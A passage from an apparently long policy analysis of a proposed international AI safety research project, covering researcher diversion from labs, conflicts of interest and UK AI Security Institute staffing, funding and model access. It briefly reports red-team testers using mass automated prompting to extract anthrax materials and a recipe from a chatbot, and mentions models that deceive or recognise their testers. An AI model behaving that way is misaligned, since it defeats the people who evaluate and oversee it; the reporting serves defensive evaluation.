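Ho and colleagues suggested dual appointments, which would bring this arrangement to AI safety. But CERN's visitors come from institutions that expect them to publish what they find. Frontier labs are rival companies, and what a researcher learns at one could be worth a lot to another, so a lab employee at the Project would constantly have to remember what she was allowed to tell her colleagues there.

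The OpenAI dispute shows how badly this can go. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. Korbak and colleagues also say that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Given OpenAI's denial, the case isn't proof that the company punishes such work, but anyone considering a dual appointment would want the rules in writing first.

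Share ownership is another obstacle. Lab researchers often own part of the company they work for, and they may keep the shares after leaving. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Axios. A dual appointee could lose money by reporting a serious fault in her employer's model, or gain by finding a fault in a rival's. The Project could keep people with shares away from tests of particular companies' models and have them work on general methods. That would protect its credibility, but some of its best-informed staff would be doing work where their knowledge is less useful.

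More limited arrangements already work. Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, a role close to the one Ho and colleagues had in mind. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a partnership between UK AISI and Google DeepMind that involves shared data and joint publications. UK AISI and Anthropic have also studied how small amounts of corrupted training data can affect a model. Beaumont, who directs the institute, mentions no exchange of staff in either case. Joint papers seem much easier to arrange than shared employees, probably because a company can decide what to reveal in each paper.

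The Project's staff could also work inside the labs. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If labs extended this to the Project, its researchers could work closely with the models without holding shares in a lab or answering to its managers. A lab could still withdraw the access, and the three dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI will use their case to justify doing so.

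### Whether safety needs more research

Some critics of a CERN for AI think that safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, rather than research capacity. They would rather have governments agree on what AI developers must not do, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In their view, a new research centre could even do harm by letting governments feel that they had acted.

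Coxon's fears support part of this. More good methods will not help a company that skips safety steps because a rival is catching up. But inspectors also need methods. A rule against models that deceive their testers is of little use if nobody can reliably detect the deception, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Political will alone would not solve the problem Korbak and colleagues describe, which is that the industry does not yet know how to safely develop models it cannot monitor, and that monitoring is getting harder.

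The objection also weakens the worry about diversion, because if more research would make little difference, losing some of the labs' research to the Project would matter little too. The labs would still need people to apply existing safeguards, and an inspectorate would need technical staff to check the labs' work. The inspectorate would have to recruit many of those staff from the same places as the Project.

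## What the hiring record of government institutes shows

Nobody has built the Project, but several governments have set up institutes that recruit from the same small field it would. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), announced in November 2023, is one of the largest. Its staff test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also do and fund research on making models safer, according to the institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

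### Money and pay at the UK institute

The British government has put £360 million behind the AI Security Institute, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It also reports having over 100 technical staff, plus people in policy, operations and strategy, whereas The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100. By either count, Britain has recruited about half as many people in under three years as Olson's estimate of OpenAI's safety staff.

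Staff below the senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. If all 100 technical staff earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about 22% of the annual budget. The institute could afford to pay much more, so government pay rules probably limit salaries more than the budget does.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%. The money would pay for more posts, grants and computing time, but it would do little to attract a senior researcher whose salary at a lab is several times the institute's maximum.

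Because of the pay limit, the institute cannot bid up researchers' wages as Goolsbee described, and a lab can easily outbid it to keep someone. The people who join have other reasons. The New York Times reported that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". This is the best evidence so far for Ho and colleagues' belief that a public body could attract very good people through its standing and purpose. It also supports the worry about diversion, because AI companies wanted these people enough to offer them millions.

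### Where the staff came from

The institute's best-known staff have varied backgrounds. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether a lab lost safety work when each person joined.

| Person | Post at UK AISI | Earlier work | Loss to a lab's safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Jade Leung | Technology chief until September 2026, then vice-chair | Led OpenAI's governance team | Policy work, not technical research |
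| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Oxford professor who also worked at Google DeepMind | Probably small |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director in May 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | None |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor | None |
| Xander Davies | Head of a team that attacks models to find weaknesses | Harvard student | Perhaps a future recruit |
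| Jasmine Wang | Team leader until 2025 | OpenAI | Unclear |

Irving is the clearest case of diversion, because he came from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team working on alignment. Paul Christiano is the clearest case of someone who had already left a lab. He ran alignment research on language models at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a non-profit research group. When he became head of AI safety at the US government's institute in 2024, the non-profit lost him, not OpenAI.

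Seven people are a poor sample of the institute's staff, and journalists are more likely to write about those who came from famous companies. The institute says only that its other technical staff have experience in leading industry, academic and non-profit labs.

The four labs in Olson's count could have lost at most 27% of their safety staff to the institute over nearly three years, or 100 of about 373 people, if all 100 of its technical staff had come straight from their safety teams. If a quarter had, the loss would be 25 people, or 7%. The true figure is probably closer to 7% or below it, since the institute also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies. But a head count understates the effect of losing a senior researcher like Irving.

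A recruit's last employer is also an imperfect measure of what the labs lost. Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. If he would otherwise have joined a lab's safety team, that lab lost a potential researcher, even though he had never worked there. But someone hired from a lab may have been about to leave it anyway.

### Where people went afterwards

Wang returned to OpenAI, which later dismissed her. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, moved to the Constellation Institute, an AI safety organisation, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Leung left her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed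 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). All three continued to work on AI, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

If most recruits do treat the job as a tour of duty, the labs may get them back, but the institute has to recruit constantly. With 100 technical staff who each stayed two years, it would have to find 50 new people every year to stay the same size, and each would need time to become useful. The Project could reduce this turnover by offering permanent careers, but then researchers it took from the labs would be less likely to return.

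Henry de Zoete had become director of the AI Security Institute by early September 2026, and by late November he shared the post with Nate Burnikell. In October the institute's job board had eight listings, including one that invited people to express interest in becoming research director. At least half were open invitations like this one rather than advertisements for a particular vacancy. An employer with plenty of money and few specific vacancies may be waiting for suitable people to appear, or it may recruit senior staff by approaching them directly.

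There is slight evidence that the institute's managers were overstretched. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a parliamentary committee's request to meet. The delay could have had many causes, though, and it is weak evidence about the researchers.

### Institutes in other places

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is close to the world's leading labs but has far less money than UK AISI. The New York Times reported that CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. That is roughly a ninth of UK AISI's annual budget, and would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each in salary and overheads, with nothing left for computing. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, almost the same as the British maximum, although agencies have some ways to pay scarce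 specialists more. A body of this size could hire a few important people from the labs, as any employer could, but not enough to seriously deplete their staff.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act, so it employs lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. Many of these people would never have worked in a lab's safety team. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, which is close to UK AISI's headcount, but the office's demand for safety researchers is probably much lower.

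Canada chose a cheaper model. Its 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a national institute, and academics do part of the research on grants, so they can stay at their universities. Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes. Each adds to the demand for the same experienced people, and a large international project might replace some of this duplicated hiring.

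### How good the work can be from outside

UK AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. The New York Times watched four of them try to get a chatbot to explain how to produce anthrax. The model refused to list the ingredients at first, but gave them both the materials and a recipe after they used a program to send it thousands of prompts. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers report their findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults and reply.

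People with the skill and permission to query a model can do this work without working at the lab. The labs' own staff may have already known of some of these weaknesses, and testers with enough time can probably break any current model. Still, the companies use the reports to strengthen their systems, so the institute adds to what their staff do. A year of this kind of testing may be worth about as much outside a lab as inside one.

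The institute is at a greater disadvantage when it studies how companies make their models. The New York Times reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained, but the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both accounts could be partly right if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Without those details, testers can show that a safeguard fails but often can't explain why.

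The institute's letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, shows the same difference. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned on 29 November 2026 that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports their finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Outside testers can measure this by setting tasks for models.

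De Zoete and Burnikell were much less certain about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. They thought it was speeding up development, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Burnham read the passage to MPs, and Byrne (2026) transcribed it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of that uncertainty is about the future and can't be removed, but much of the evidence on how far AI already speeds up research is inside the companies. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was dated, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track.

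The letter also supports the case for more safety research, wherever it takes place. It says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Losing access to new models

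In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats had raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

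Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House was therefore asking for a delay, not a permanent refusal. But a delay can remove most of the value of testing before release, because a company is much less likely to change a model its customers already use.

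The institute can still test at least some American models. The letter's finding on cyber tasks covers models released since February. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news feed, listed a report that OpenAI models had passed what it described as the hardest UK cybersecurity test. Neither item shows whether the institute again has access to such models before their public release.

The dispute shows that a large budget does not secure access. UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, but the American government could put its own testers first because the companies are American. The EU's AI Act offers another route by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. UK AISI has no such power and relies on companies' consent.

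Companies seem more willing to give public bodies the products they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury. That is up to twice the £100 million the government is spending on it. But a company can provide credits for less than their face value and without revealing how it builds its models, so they are a poor guide to what a lab would give the Project's safety researchers.

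Burnham has proposed something closer to what those researchers would need. On 30 November 2026 he told MPs that independent experts, who could be "embedded within the AI labs", should check whether developers are managing risks effectively. The Straits Times reported that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. He wants an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Even if the labs accepted, the experts might not be able to publish what they learned. At the same hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on its safety practices.

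### What carries over to an international project

UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring about diversion, but that may be because its pay is low. The institute attracts people willing to give up a lot of money, and there cannot be many of them. The Project might be able to set its own salaries. If it offered senior researchers $1 million a year, it would appeal to many people at the labs who would never consider £145,000, and it would probably take a larger share of its staff from the labs than the institute has.

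The Project might also hire from the institutes. UK AISI's technical staff would be obvious recruits, since they have experience with frontier models and have already chosen public service over higher pay. If 50 of them moved, the labs would lose nobody, but Britain would lose about half of its technical team and the total number of safety researchers in the world would stay the same. Governments could avoid this by merging parts of their institutes into the Project, though they would then have fewer experts of their own to call on in an emergency.

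The institutes' work also differs from the Project's, because they mostly test models. That work suits people outside the labs fairly well, so the institutes' success is weaker evidence about research on training methods or the inner workings of models. The Project would need deeper access for that research, and the September dispute suggests that the United States would have to be a willing member. Even then, the US government might insist on seeing each new American model first.

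Nobody has measured what the labs lost when people left for an institute. Comparing team sizes would not be enough, because the field has been growing by about a fifth each year, so a team can lose its best researcher and still be larger a year later. Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. UK AISI could ask each recruit what other job they would have taken, and publish the totals. The labs could record how long each vacated post stayed empty, who filled it, and which projects stopped in the meantime.
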